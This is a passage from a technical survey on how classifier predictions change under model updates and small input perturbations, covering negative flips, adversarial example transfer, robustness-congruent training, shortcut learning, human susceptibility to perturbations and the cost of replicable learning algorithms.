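Adam and colleagues report a method only if it is as accurate as ordinary retraining. When the new model is more accurate than the old one, the combination therefore can't have reached its low rate of 0.63% by simply copying the old model.

Unlike ensembles, fallback works with a single network that is already in use. It doubles the computation for each prediction, and calculating the average confidence requires saved copies of the model from many points in training or an approximation. The experiments cover only one update. After a second update, some of the answers that users rely on will come from the oldest model, so the company must keep three models running or risk losing those answers.

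Sheng and Lu tested a simple fallback in three of the language model updates they studied, sending the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. Only the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on programming problems showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 problems. In the other two updates, the fallback lost roughly as many correct answers as it restored, or the difference was too small to matter. Sheng and Lu also chose the risk indicators after seeing the results, so even the one gain needs confirmation on new questions.

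### What each method costs

The table gives the compute each method needs, in multiples of one ordinary training run and one ordinary prediction. It leaves out compute for the old model, except where a method has to run that model for every prediction.

| Method | What it keeps stable | Training | Prediction | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, seven attack steps | Labels within a stated distance, without proof | About 8 | 1 | CIFAR-10: 95.2% to 87.3% in the 2017 experiment |
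| Randomised smoothing | Labels within a proved L2 distance | About 1, with noisy images | Up to 100,000 for a certificate | ImageNet: about 76% to 67% with σ = 0.25 |
| Focal distillation | The old model's correct answers | About 1 | 1 | 0.2 points lower for equal models, 4.1 lower in a large upgrade |
| Ensembles of 16 | Answers across seeds | 16 | 16 | About 4 points higher |
| Co-distillation | Answers across seeds | 2 | 1 | Sometimes higher |
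| Bagging with five networks | Answers across data samples | 5 | 5 | No loss |
| Twin-bootstrap | Answers across data samples | About 2 | 2 | 0.7 points lower on average, 7.1 at worst |
| Margin-preserving training | Correct answers on old classes | 2 | 1 | Little change overall, often worse on new classes |
| Fallback on confidence | The old model's answers | 1 | 2 | No loss in the reported image tests |

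The reductions in churn and negative flips were measured on different updates, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The choice of method depends first on what varies between training runs. Averaging over seeds does little if the changes come from the data sample, and it cannot restore margins lost when new classes are added. Replay is another option if the old data are still available and the update continues from the old parameters.

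Keeping labels consistent both across near-identical inputs and after retraining requires combining methods, which multiplies the amount of training. An ensemble of 16 adversarially trained networks would take about 128 times as much training as one ordinary network. A low negative flip rate on unaltered images doesn't show whether the new model still resists the perturbations that the old one resisted.

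## What retraining does to adversarial examples

An attacker builds an adversarial example against one particular model by altering an image so that the model mislabels it, while keeping the altered image within a small L2 or L-infinity distance of the original. Retraining the model may restore the correct label, but it may also make other images vulnerable that used to withstand attack.

### One expression for both changes

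Let g(w, x) be the margin of input x in a classifier with parameters w. If an attacker adds δ to the input and training adds Δw to the parameters, the margin becomes approximately

$$g(w+\Delta w,\; x+\delta) \;\approx\; g(w,x) + \nabla_x g \cdot \delta + \nabla_w g \cdot \Delta w$$

The input gradient $\nabla_x g$ and the parameter gradient $\nabla_w g$ give the rate at which the margin $g$ rises with each input value and each parameter. After small changes to the input and the parameters, the new margin is approximately the old margin plus the dot product of each change with its gradient. The label is wrong once this sum falls below zero, so a wide old margin protects against both changes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* argues that, when a model is updated, a slight shift in the decision boundary can make even a confident correct prediction wrong if the margin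 is small. The margin has to be wide relative to the gradients, because multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the margin and both gradients equally.

The two gradients can have very different sizes. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the score is wx + b for class A and always 0 for class B. If the true class is A, the margin is wx + b. Its gradient with respect to the input is w, and its gradient with respect to the parameter w is x. All four cases in the table start with a margin of 1.

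| w | b | x | Margin after x falls by 0.2 | Margin after w falls by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | −9 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | −99 | 10 | −1 | −1 |

When w is 0, the classifier ignores its input, so no attack can change the label, but retraining still can. Low sensitivity to the input therefore doesn't imply low sensitivity to the parameters, and the second row shows that the reverse doesn't hold either.

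Adding 2 to b raises every margin to 3, so no single change in the table reverses a label, but an attack and retraining together still can. In the last row, with b = −97, the margin is 3 at the start, 1 after the attack alone, 1 after the retraining alone, and −0.96 after both. The expression gives −1 because it leaves out the product of the two changes, 0.2 × 0.2. The retrained classifier still labels the unaltered input correctly, but it mislabels the attacked input, which the original classifier labeled correctly.

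The expression is accurate only for small changes. A single attack can change the input too much for it to hold, and retraining from scratch usually changes the weights too much. If the new network has a different architecture, Δw is undefined. Researchers then have to run both models and compare the results.

### Adversarial examples on a network trained on other data

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with hidden layers of 123 and 456. They trained a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the second half. Each network misclassified about 2% of the test digits.

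For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each test digit's label, then ran the other two networks on the altered digits. They repeated the test with the perturbations enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, measured as per-pixel averages. (This is an increase of about two thirds, although the paper gives it as 40%.) The table gives the error rates.

| Perturbations made for | Network tested | Size as found | Enlarged to 0.1 |
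|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, second half | 100-100, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100, second half | 123-456, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
| None (random noise of similar size) | 100-100, second half | 2.4% | 2.7% |

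With perturbations at their original size, most adversarial examples no longer fooled a network trained on the other half of the data. A new search against that network still fooled it on every digit, with perturbations of about the same size (0.058 on average, compared with 0.062).

The smallest perturbations transfer poorly partly because the search stops as soon as the label changes. The old network's margin is then barely below zero, so a slight difference in the new network is enough to restore the correct label. Suppose the margin falls at a steady rate along the perturbation and reaches zero at a size of 0.06. For a perturbation of size 0.1, the margin is below zero by two thirds of its original value, so the new network has to differ much more to classify the digit correctly.

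The direction of the perturbation matters too. Suppose two linear classifiers have equal margins and equally long input gradients, and let c be the cosine similarity of those gradients. A perturbation along one classifier's gradient lowers the other's margin only c times as fast, so it has to be 1/c times as large to change the other's label as to change the first's. Making the perturbation two thirds larger is enough only if c is at least 0.6.

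The second network misclassified 43% of the enlarged examples, compared with 2.7% for noise, which shows that networks trained on separate data share many of their nearby errors. This would be expected if both networks had learned the same fragile but predictive patterns. The errors also depend partly on the particular network, since the second one classified the other 57% correctly.

Adversarial examples transferred better between networks that shared training data than between networks that shared an architecture. Examples with enlarged perturbations fooled a network of different width 96% to 98% of the time when it was trained on the same half of the data, but fooled a network trained on the other half only 22% to 50% of the time. This comparison covers only three small networks from 2013. No two of them shared both training data and architecture, so the test cannot isolate the effect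 of the random seed.

In a separate test on training digits, Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations, averaging 0.14 in size, for a linear classifier with an extremely strong penalty on large weights. These perturbations caused two networks with hidden layers to misclassify 48.1% and 47% of the digits, about ten times as many as random noise of twice the size did. Attackers can therefore use a much simpler model than their target to find many effective perturbations.

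### Images that fool networks with different seeds

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) also compared networks that differed only in their random initial parameters, but they used another type of image. They generated patterns in which a person would usually recognise no object, but that a network classified with high confidence. These "fooling images" are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far, because they don't start from a correctly classified photograph and need not be close to one.

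An evolutionary algorithm generated the images. It stores the best image so far for each class, then repeatedly picks one at random and alters it. The altered image replaces the stored one in any class where the network gives it higher confidence. In the version used for the tests below, each image comes from a small function that calculates a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns. For AlexNet, the median confidence reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for photographs that the network classified correctly (86.7%).

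Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their initial parameters gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them. With 1,000 classes, unrelated labels would hardly ever agree. Two MNIST networks agreed on 46.0% of such images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on only 17% to 21%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because many of the images contain real features of the class. The "starfish" image, for example, has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

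High confidence transferred between networks less often than the label did. Both ImageNet networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1% of the images.

### Retraining on the images that fooled the old network

An obvious remedy is to collect the fooling images, label them as such and train again. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class for them to MNIST and trained a new network. They then evolved new images to fool it, added those to the eleventh class, and repeated this until they had 15 networks. The class started with 6,000 images and grew by 1,000 each time, until it made up about a quarter of the training set.

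The retrained networks recognised old fooling images, but the evolutionary algorithm kept producing new ones. The median confidence in the new images was 99.99% for the first network and 99.15% for the fifteenth. It fell to 72.5% for the fourth and 76.1% for the seventh, but recovered in the next round both times. The error rate on real digits stayed between 0.83% and 1.01%.

Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a new class, about seven times the number in a typical class. After one round of retraining, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the new class was not over-represented.

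They suspect the difference arises because these regular patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the new ImageNet network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of image generator. The network assigned 45 of them to the fooling class, although it had never seen such pictures in training. It had evidently learned to detect the generator's style, so the drop to 11.7% is only weak evidence that retraining protects against fooling images made in other ways.

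The MNIST result occurs because each round of training corrects the decision boundary near the adversarial images already found, and the next search finds others that the new network still misclassifies. Adversarial training instead repeats the search at every training step.

Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data of an MNIST network, continually replacing old examples with new ones. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a penalty on large weights. They saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of intermediate layers. The test error was measured on unaltered digits, so the improvement doesn't show that the network became harder to attack.

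### Robustness negative flips

An update can also make individual images easier to attack while the model as a whole becomes more robust. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues call such a case a robustness negative flip. With $h_A$ for the old model and $h_B$ for the new one, its rate over a test set S is

$$\text{RNF}(h_A,h_B) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \mathbf{1}\,[\,h_A(x'_i)=y_i \text{ and } h_B(x''_i)\neq y_i\,]$$

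Here $x'_i$ is the perturbed version of image i that the attack finds against the old model, and $x''_i$ is the one it finds against the new model. An image counts as a robustness negative flip if the attack fails on the old model and succeeds on the new one. The attack is rerun on the original image for the new model, unlike in a transfer test, which reuses the same altered image. If the old model withstands the attack and the new one misclassifies even the unaltered image, that image counts as both an ordinary and a robustness negative flip, but such cases were rare.

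The rate is an estimate, since a better attack might have succeeded on some images that seemed safe with the old model.

Angioni and colleagues compared seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers built to resist changes of up to 8/255. They attacked each on 2,000 test images with 50 steps of a refined version of projected gradient descent. The error rate under attack ranged from 44.15% for the least robust model to 36.70% for the most robust. Replacing a model with a more robust one still produced robustness negative flips on roughly 2% to 6% of the images.

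In the worst of the updates examined in detail, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. Robustness negative flips, where an image changes from safe to vulnerable, occurred on 6.30% of the images, so another 7.20% must have changed from vulnerable to safe. The update therefore changed the outcome on 13.5% of the images, although the error rate fell by less than one percentage point.

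The ordinary negative flip rate for this update was lower, at 3.34%, mainly because the models made fewer errors on unaltered images. Robustness negative flips occurred at 27% of the rate expected if the models' errors were independent, and ordinary negative flips at 30%, so the models agreed about as well under attack as on unaltered images.

The seven models differ in architecture and training method. Angioni and colleagues did not include two robust models that differ only in their random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these flips would occur without any intended change.

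### Penalising lost robustness

To reduce these flips, Angioni and colleagues propose robustness-congruent adversarial training. It starts from a finished model that is more robust than the old one, called the source model, and continues training it. For each training image, it searches for the perturbation that maximises the following loss, and then adjusts the parameters to lower it:

$$\gamma\, J(w,x',y) + \alpha\, D(s_w(x'),\, s_{\text{src}}(x')) + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[h_{\text{old}}(x')=y]\; D(s_w(x'),\, s_{\text{old}}(x'))$$

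J is the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed image x′, and D is half the squared distance between two models' class scores, as in focal distillation. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1. The α term keeps the model close to the source model everywhere, and the β term pulls it towards the old model only where the old model classifies the perturbed image correctly.

Suppose the weights are α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.7, and D is 0.2 for the source model and 0.5 for the old one. The total is 0.07 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.37 if the old model classifies the perturbed image correctly, and 0.17 if it doesn't.

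This differs from applying focal distillation to perturbed images, which pulls the new model towards the old one on every image, even those the old model gets wrong. Angioni and colleagues also tested that method, focal distillation on unaltered images, and replacing the old model directly with the source model.

They chose updates in which the new model was better on both unaltered and attacked images and kept the ten with the most robustness negative flips. For each distillation method, they continued training the source model for 12 epochs and used separate validation images to choose the weights. The table gives averages over the ten updates.

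| Update method | Error, unaltered images | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Focal distillation, unaltered images | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Focal distillation, perturbed images | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

Focal distillation on unaltered images gave the lowest error rate and the fewest ordinary negative flips, but continued training on those images overwrote much of the robustness the source model had learned from perturbed ones. In one update, the error rate fell from 12.9% to 5.4% on unaltered images but rose from 40.7% to 84.1% under attack. Ordinary negative flips fell to 1.1%, so measuring only those would have made the update look successful.

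Robustness-congruent training avoided that damage but reduced robustness negative flips by an average of only 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 images. The rate of these flips fell in seven updates and rose in three, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.85 points to a rise of 1.00. The benefit was clearer on unaltered images, where negative flips fell by one point and the error rate by 1.6 points.

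Angioni and colleagues emphasise the sum of the two kinds of negative flip. Their method had the lowest sum in eight of the ten updates, but most of the improvement comes from unaltered images. The comparison also does not include the method without the β term, so it cannot separate the effect of the old model from that of 12 more epochs of adversarial training.

They also prove that, with a limit on new errors added to the training problem, the trained model still approaches the best classifier that satisfies the limit as the training set grows. The gap shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The proof assumes that the old model is independent of the new training data and that training finds the best solution. The first assumption doesn't hold in the experiments, which reuse CIFAR-10 images that the old models were trained on, and the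 second is hard to guarantee for neural networks.

### Does robust training make labels more stable under retraining?

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, tested whether a classifier whose predictions stay the same under tiny changes to its inputs is also stable under tiny changes to its training data. For each dataset, they trained a baseline network and then 100 others, each with a different training example removed. They kept the initial parameters the same and turned off the random variation in GPU calculations. Then they counted the inputs whose label changed in at least one of the 100 networks. This gives a higher figure than churn, which compares only two networks. In one case on Adult, a set of census records, removing one man's record changed about 2% of the predictions, whereas about 10% changed in at least one of the retrained networks.

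Adversarial training made the labels less stable. The share of affected inputs roughly doubled on most of the datasets, according to *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, and nearly tripled on German Credit, a small set of loan records. On Adult it rose from about 10% to about 25%. Brain recordings of epileptic seizures were a partial exception: training with projected gradient descent made no difference, but TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between predictions on original and perturbed inputs, raised the share. (The introduction mentions up to five times as many affected inputs, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

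Lower accuracy could explain part of the increase, since networks that make more errors usually disagree more. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, adversarial training with projected gradient descent raised the error rate from 8.9% to 21.2%, so a doubling there is unsurprising. But on Adult the error rate rose only from 15.8% to 17.7%, far too little to explain the increase from 10% to 25%.

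Black and Fredrikson suggest that adversarial training makes the boundary more sensitive to individual examples because it trains the network to give the same label throughout the region around each one. Removing an example then removes that constraint from the whole region. They also cite earlier findings that it is easier to infer which examples a network was trained on if it was adversarially trained, which would be consistent with single examples having more influence.

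Randomised smoothing had little effect on the share of affected inputs for most datasets. This agrees with the margin expression, because smoothing makes a trained network less sensitive to its input but does not remove the differences between training runs.

These experiments compare robust and ordinary networks only when the training data change and the seed stays fixed. Black and Fredrikson also varied the seed for ordinary networks and found an effect similar in size to that of removing a training example, larger on two datasets and smaller on two others. So adversarial training would plausibly also increase churn between seeds, but testing that would require training robust networks with different seeds on the same data.

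## What these inconsistencies show about what a classifier has learned

A classifier can label 95% of new photographs correctly and still change some of those labels after a faint perturbation to the image or a second training run. Neither result is enough to show whether the classifier has learned what the classes are.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Suppose a finished classifier misclassifies 5% of 10,000 test images. If the images are independent draws from the data distribution, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far this share can be from the true risk. With n images, the gap is at most

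$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is 1.4 percentage points, so the true error rate is very probably between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The inequality doesn't apply to the training images, because training chose the parameters to fit them. A generalisation bound has to allow for this. Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*, prove one for training procedures whose results depend little on the sample. Take a procedure with random seeds and two independent training samples, and let ρ be the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the two resulting distributions of classifiers. The average error on the training sample is then within

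$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\rho}$$

of the average true error, with probability at least $1-\delta-4\sqrt{\rho}$. Both averages are over the seeds. If ρ is 0.0001, the gap for 10,000 examples is at most 2.4 points with a probability of at least 91%. If ρ is 0.1, the stated probability is below zero, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Even a tight bound on a classifier's risk does not determine its label for a single input. Reversing an accurate classifier's label for one photograph changes its risk by at most the probability of drawing exactly that photograph, which is practically zero. Two classifiers can therefore have practically the same accuracy and still disagree about that photograph.

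A bound can cover nearby inputs if the loss counts an image as an error whenever the classifier mislabels any input within a stated distance of it. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound on the share of new images with such an error nearby, but it still doesn't identify which images they are.

High accuracy therefore supports only the conclusion that the classifier labels most inputs from the same source correctly. If it had learned the concept "cat", we would expect it to label cats correctly in other settings too, which the bound doesn't cover. But a nearby error doesn't prove that the classifier has learned nothing like the concept. The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres had nearby errors, yet it agreed with the true rule almost everywhere.

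### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the objects could be anywhere. It had learned to use the objects' location instead of their shape.

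The table shows which tests various rules for this task would pass. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels also works. The memorising rule is an added example of overfitting.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Objects moved | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Memorise each training picture | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
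| Location | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Number of white pixels | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Shape | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An ordinary test set can't separate location, pixel count and shape, because all three rules pass it.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia there to make its predictions. Suppose 90% of one hospital's scans show pneumonia and 10% of another's do. A classifier that identifies the hospital and predicts the more common label there would be 90% accurate on new scans from these two hospitals, without using any sign of the disease.

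Shortcuts could contribute to both kinds of inconsistency. If a classifier relies on a faint texture, a faint perturbation can alter that texture and so change the label. If several rules fit the training data equally well, two training runs may learn different ones. That would explain why the networks trained by D'Amour and colleagues, which differed only in their random seeds, had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs but not on pixelated ones.

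Calling such a rule wrong is harder to justify. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". The labels of the star and moon pictures fit location as well as shape, so the network's rule was consistent with its data. The people who chose the pictures failed to rule location out. Imitating people isn't always the aim, since a hospital may want a system that finds signs of disease that doctors miss. Animals use unintended cues too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint, though their only source is a personal communication.

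Many label changes don't involve shortcuts. A shortcut has to predict the label on ordinary data, but aliasing can change a label just by removing a filter response, and a new network trained on Nakkiran's perturbed images learned nothing useful for classifying photographs. To show that a classifier uses a shortcut, we therefore need more than an adversarial example; we need separate evidence that the altered pattern predicts the label.

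### Patterns that people cannot see

A pattern that people never use may still be real. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) starts from the experiment in which a network trained on perturbed, relabelled images could then classify ordinary photographs, and connects it with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why we expect emeralds to stay green. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colours after that date.

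The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped which similarities we notice, and that noticing green things helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust our own categories, but doesn't show that other categories would fail. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may succeed because they use complicated patterns that people cannot grasp.

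He doesn't conclude that every predictive pattern is real, because besides signal and noise there are artefacts, which the method of observation or processing helps to create. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Similarly, when a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, it overshoots next to the jump by about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves only moves the overshoot closer to the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

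Buckner proposes two ways to tell real patterns from artefacts. One is to train very different kinds of model on the same data and check whether the same pattern reappears. The other is to change the pattern and see what happens. If changing a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably not an artefact. The transfer experiments of Szegedy and colleagues are a weak version of the first test, because their networks were all of a similar kind and learned from digits from the same source, so they could all have learned the same artefact.

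Buckner's argument is open to several objections. He says that the researchers who replied to the relabelling experiment largely replicated and extended it, but Nakkiran's result shows that some perturbations carry no useful pattern. Buckner also takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, whereas Ilyas and colleagues defined it by whether a small perturbation can make the feature indicate the wrong label, so a non-robust feature could be perfectly comprehensible. The relabelling experiment tested the new network on photographs from the original dataset, which cannot show whether the patterns would hold elsewhere. Similarly, in Goodman's example, emeralds examined before the chosen date cannot show whether all emeralds are green or grue.

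Buckner himself raises the difficulty that what counts as an artefact depends on someone's purpose. If a film director adds lens flares deliberately, for example, they are part of the picture. The experiments support the claim that classifiers use some predictive patterns that people don't, but whether to call those patterns mistakes or discoveries depends on where they still hold and what the classifier is for.

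### Different inputs with the same internal representation

A network can also be too insensitive to changes in its input. In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik searched for very different images that produce nearly the same values inside a network. Such images exist because networks commonly replace negative results with zero. Suppose a layer takes three numbers and has two units, which compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_3$ before this replacement.

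| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 5) | 2 | −4 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2, 50) | 2 | −50 | (2, 0) |

All later layers receive identical numbers, so both inputs must get the same label with the same confidence. Li and colleagues prove that if a layer has d inputs and $N_+$ of its units are positive for some input, that input belongs to a region of at least $d - N_+$ dimensions in which every point gives the same output. Their MNIST network had 784 inputs and 256 first-layer units, so the region around any digit has at least 528 dimensions. Parts of that region may lie outside the valid range of pixel values, so the theorem alone doesn't show that it contains other images.

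Li and colleagues started from a different picture and searched for images whose first-layer values nearly matched those of a 7. They found five that a person could easily tell were not 7s. The classifier labeled all 2,000 random mixtures of these images as 7s with practically full confidence. For a pretrained ImageNet network, they altered a photograph of a church, using only pieces of real photographs, until the network's internal values for it matched those for a cleaver. The network labeled all 2,000 mixtures of the resulting images as cleavers, with an average probability of 80%.

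A classifier has to ignore some differences between inputs, such as those between two handwritten 7s. This insensitivity becomes a fault when the ignored difference changes the true class, and tests with small perturbations miss this fault.

People have blind spots of this kind too. *MAME*, a study of human vision and networks, uses the word "metamers" for physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For example, the right mixture of red and green light looks the same to us as pure yellow light. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports that people and networks ignore different things. According to Reznik and colleagues, it also found that people's ability to recognise one model's metamers closely tracked other models' ability to recognise them, which suggests that much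 of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network.

### Whether people make the same errors

People don't normally mistake a faintly altered bear for a truck, which suggests that human vision differs in kind from a classifier's. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring in the eye, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations changed pixels by 32 of 255 brightness levels, enough to notice but too little to change what the picture shows. Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and people then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

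For comparison, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but destroys its effect on networks. Most participants were less accurate with the adversarial version than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance for all three pairs, so the perturbations did more than make the images harder to recognise.

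In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) with brief viewing. The average increase was about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66). This appears to be the same experiment, not a replication, because the number of participants is identical for every pair of classes. Part of the effect may also come from perturbations covering useful details. When other people had unlimited time to distinguish cats from dogs, they still made slightly more errors with the adversarial images than with the flipped versions (13.5% against 8.9%).

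The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues avoid both brief viewing and large perturbations. In one, people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With no time limit, they decided which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, which looked more like a truck. Across perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels, they chose the same version as networks would 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The preferred version changed with the question, so people weren't simply choosing the sharper picture.

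The effect was much weaker in people than in networks. At 2 brightness levels, people's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time, with a Cohen's d of 0.18. A network not used to make the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time. Even at 16 levels, people made few errors when naming the object in a single picture. The perturbations therefore influenced people's close comparisons but rarely changed the labels they gave.

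Other agreement between people and networks may come from guesswork. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often guess a machine's label for an adversarial image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. They can also guess a machine's label without seeing the labelled object in the image themselves.

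Perturbations can affect people much more if they are made using a robust (adversarially trained) network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked people to sort pictures into nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network had hardly any effect, but those from a robust network, with an L2 size of 30, changed about 90% of the answers. When the perturbation was designed to make people see a particular animal, they chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 30 averages about 20 brightness levels per value, far more than most attacks on networks use. A perturbation still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a robust network. It is also unclear whether people are making errors with perturbations this large, because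 if nearly everyone sees a different animal, the picture's true class may have changed.

Robust networks still don't divide images into classes as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four adversarially trained classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because a person who agrees with one classifier in a pair disagrees with the other, so the informative result is that none matched people much better than the others. The researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3%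 of the time.

People and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, though people respond much less. This evidence does not establish that they differ in kind. Researchers can compute a network's gradient but not a person's, so these studies used only perturbations computed from networks, and nobody knows how vulnerable people would be to perturbations designed for the human visual system. The comparison also leaves out retraining, because researchers cannot retrain a person from scratch.

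### What it takes to get the same classifier again

It is tempting to treat a classifier's label for a loan applicant as something the data have revealed about that person. But as the work on predictive multiplicity and Jordan's calibration argument imply, equally good models can give the same person different labels. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, studied what a training procedure would have to do to avoid this. They call an algorithm A ρ-reproducible if

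$$\Pr_{S_1, S_2, r}\,[\,A(S_1; r) = A(S_2; r)\,] \ge 1-\rho$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent samples from the same distribution, and r is a string of random numbers that both runs share. Later work uses the word "replicable" for the same property.

The definition is much stricter than low churn, because the two runs must usually return exactly the same classifier. They therefore disagree about any given applicant with probability at most ρ, however unusual the applicant is. The classifier they both return can still mislabel applicants and have adversarial examples.

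Randomness helps make results repeatable. Suppose two laboratories estimate the share of positive cases in a population as 0.548 and 0.552. If they round to the nearest tenth, they report 0.5 and 0.6. More data would bring their estimates closer together, but the estimates may still round differently if the true share lies on a rounding border, such as 0.55. Impagliazzo and colleagues use the shared string to shift the borders at random, keeping them 0.1 apart and in the same place for both laboratories. The laboratories then report different values only if a border falls between their estimates, which has a probability of 0.004/0.1, or 4%, wherever the true share lies.

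To reduce that 4% to 1%, the gap between the estimates has to be four times smaller. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so this takes 16 times as much data. In general, estimating an average to within τ normally takes a number of examples proportional to 1/τ², and doing it replicably takes about

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2\rho^2}$$

Limiting the chance of disagreement to 10% therefore requires roughly 100 times as much data as ordinary estimation, and limiting it to 1% requires 10,000 times as much.

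Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, using the example of an algorithm that must decide whether a coin favours heads or tails by at least τ. A simplified argument gives the same bound. With the random string fixed, the algorithm's answer must switch at some point as the coin's true probability of heads rises from ½ − τ to ½ + τ. Within about 1/√n of that point, two samples of n flips often lead to different answers. Changing the random string can move this unstable stretch within the range but cannot remove it. A coin picked at random from the range therefore falls in the unstable stretch with probability about 1/(τ√n), and keeping that probability below ρ takes about 1/(τ²ρ²) flips.

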